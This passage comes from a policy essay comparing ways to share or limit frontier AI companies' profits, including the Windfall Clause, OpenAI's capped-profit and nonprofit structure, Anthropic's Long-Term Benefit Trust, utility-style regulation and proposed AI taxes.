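The menu lets the company choose between a fixed price of $97.5 million and a contract that pays $51.25 million plus half its costs. In easy territory, the company takes the fixed price and makes all the possible savings. In difficult territory, it would lose money at that price, so it chooses the other contract and makes only half the savings. The regulator must leave a company in easy territory $2.5 million in profit, because the company could earn that much by pretending its territory was difficult. The regulator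 could reduce this profit only by repaying a larger share of costs in the second contract, and then a company in difficult territory would save even less. When the regulator can't tell which kind of territory a company has, no contract can produce every saving and leave no excess profit.

In 1995 the Federal Communications Commission offered local telephone companies a menu. They could accept an X of 4.0% or 4.7% and share high profits with their customers, or accept an X of 5.3% and keep all their profits. Most of the large companies chose 5.3%, presumably because they expected to beat it. Two years later the commission replaced the menu with an X of 6.5% for everyone. Companies that expect a regulator to raise X in this way will hide how much they can save.

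A nonprofit could offer AI investors a choice between, say, a cap of six times their money and a cap of three times plus a small share of everything above it. Investors who expected enormous profits would prefer the second, so their choices would reveal something about what they expected. But to set good terms, the nonprofit would need a fair idea of what the company might earn, which nobody had in 2019.

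### The Windfall Clause

A developer could also promise part of its profits to the public without capping anyone's returns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a share of any extremely large profits. The share would rise with a company's yearly profit as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

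| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part donated |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% on about $2.4 trillion of that profit and 20% on about $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

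O'Keefe and colleagues required that the company keep at least half of every extra dollar, so that it would always want to earn more and would have less reason to evade the clause. In the 20% bracket, an owner with full control would keep 80 cents of each dollar saved, enough to discourage most padding of costs. Overcharging through a wholly owned affiliate would gain the owner 20 cents on the dollar, compared with a full dollar under a hard cap. But owners who keep most of the gains from a risky release have little extra reason to be careful. The race model suggests that a clause could still make companies more cautious if every competitor signed and cared about what the donations paid for.

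The clause would also raise much less than OpenAI's cap could have. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a developer that made $1 trillion in a year would owe about $9 billion. If OpenAI had paid all its capped claims and then distributed $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received all of it.

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a company with a 1% chance of reaching their $5 trillion scenario would face an expected cost of about $650 million in present value. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015, and they took this as evidence that companies could afford to sign. But as with OpenAI's cap, a promise with a low expected cost can become expensive to keep if the company succeeds.

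They conceded that companies might find loopholes and that taxation might be better overall. But they said the clause requires the consent of individual companies instead of a political majority, and could send money abroad, which most taxes don't.

### A nonprofit shareholder, or control without a cap

OpenAI's present structure gives its nonprofit a share of every dollar distributed. This repairs the cap's main weakness on costs, because the other shareholders always benefit from savings. But it doesn't make them more cautious than owners with no cap. If the nonprofit owns 26% of the company, the others receive 74% of the payout with or without a risky release, so they would accept the same chance of disaster as uncapped owners. The nonprofit's percentage stake also shrinks when the company issues new shares, unless the nonprofit buys some of them.

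In 2023 Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company who would elect a growing number of its directors and eventually a majority. Investors keep all their returns, so the Trust causes none of the distortions of a profit cap, but it also raises no money for the public.

The Trust therefore has to work entirely through the trustees' choice of directors. In principle, they can select people who would turn down a dangerous release however profitable it looked, whereas a cap only makes investors less eager for one. But under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Weiss adds that even directors who share the public's interests may give in to investors if the company would otherwise fail. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of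 $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lévesque. The company still needs investors to pay for its computing, though its position isn't desperate.

The Trust would combine well with a cap, because each does something the other can't. OpenAI had both a cap and a controlling nonprofit until 2025. The combination failed partly because the same board, which depended on investors for money, had to both control the company and protect the residual.

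### Proposals to regulate or tax AI developers

Sam Altman said in 2026 that he could imagine intelligence becoming "a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman (2026) cites the remark in *AI as a Public Utility* and explains how lawmakers might take the idea literally. American utility law once covered grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. Its aims included reliable service, wide access and equal treatment of customers as well as fair prices, so a government could regulate AI as a utility without limiting profits. Narechania and Sitaraman argued earlier, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for applying this body of law to AI.

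Most of the detailed proposals would not limit profits. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes neutrality rules for developers that supply their models to other companies, similar to net neutrality rules for internet providers. *After the AI Crash* mentions rate-of-return and price regulation as traditional tools, but its starting list for AI models contains only nondiscrimination and interoperability (requiring different companies' products to work together). There seems to be no detailed plan for setting an AI developer's allowed return.

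The best argument for such a plan is that the market is concentrated. *After the AI Crash* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google collect 88% of the revenue from large AI models. But a high share of revenue doesn't prove that a company can overcharge, and rivals a few months behind limit what the leaders can charge. A commission would also have to decide how much of a developer's spending on computers, failed experiments and very high salaries was reasonable. In *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews (2026) argues that the regulators of electricity, aviation and communications made those industries rigid when they needed to adapt. Crews blames them for untold billions in lost wealth without giving an estimate, but the point about rigidity applies strongly to AI, where costs and products would change several times between rate cases.

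Taxes are a more popular idea. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including a windfall profits tax, a tax on AI companies' revenue and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A company can lower its bill under a profits tax by padding its costs, but not under a revenue tax. However, a 5% revenue tax would have taken $500 million from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, despite its heavy losses.

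Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would do this directly, by imposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and putting that stock in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the government (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

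At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, half the stock would be worth $426 billion. The remaining shareholders would still gain from every saving, so the tax wouldn't encourage padding costs. But investors might not believe that the government would impose the tax only once. If they saw a 20% chance of another such tax before they were paid, they would need a payout about 11% higher.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* objects that a government with shares in AI companies would end up deciding which firms and technologies deserve support, and it favors broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry instead. It also cites reports that Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about government stakes or profit sharing. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*,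 suggests that the companies may want such deals as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make money.

A public stake could provide that insurance by giving the government a reason to protect the companies. If a release could raise OpenAI's value by several hundred billion dollars, a government that owned half the stock would gain half of the increase, and it might also be the only authority able to stop the release.
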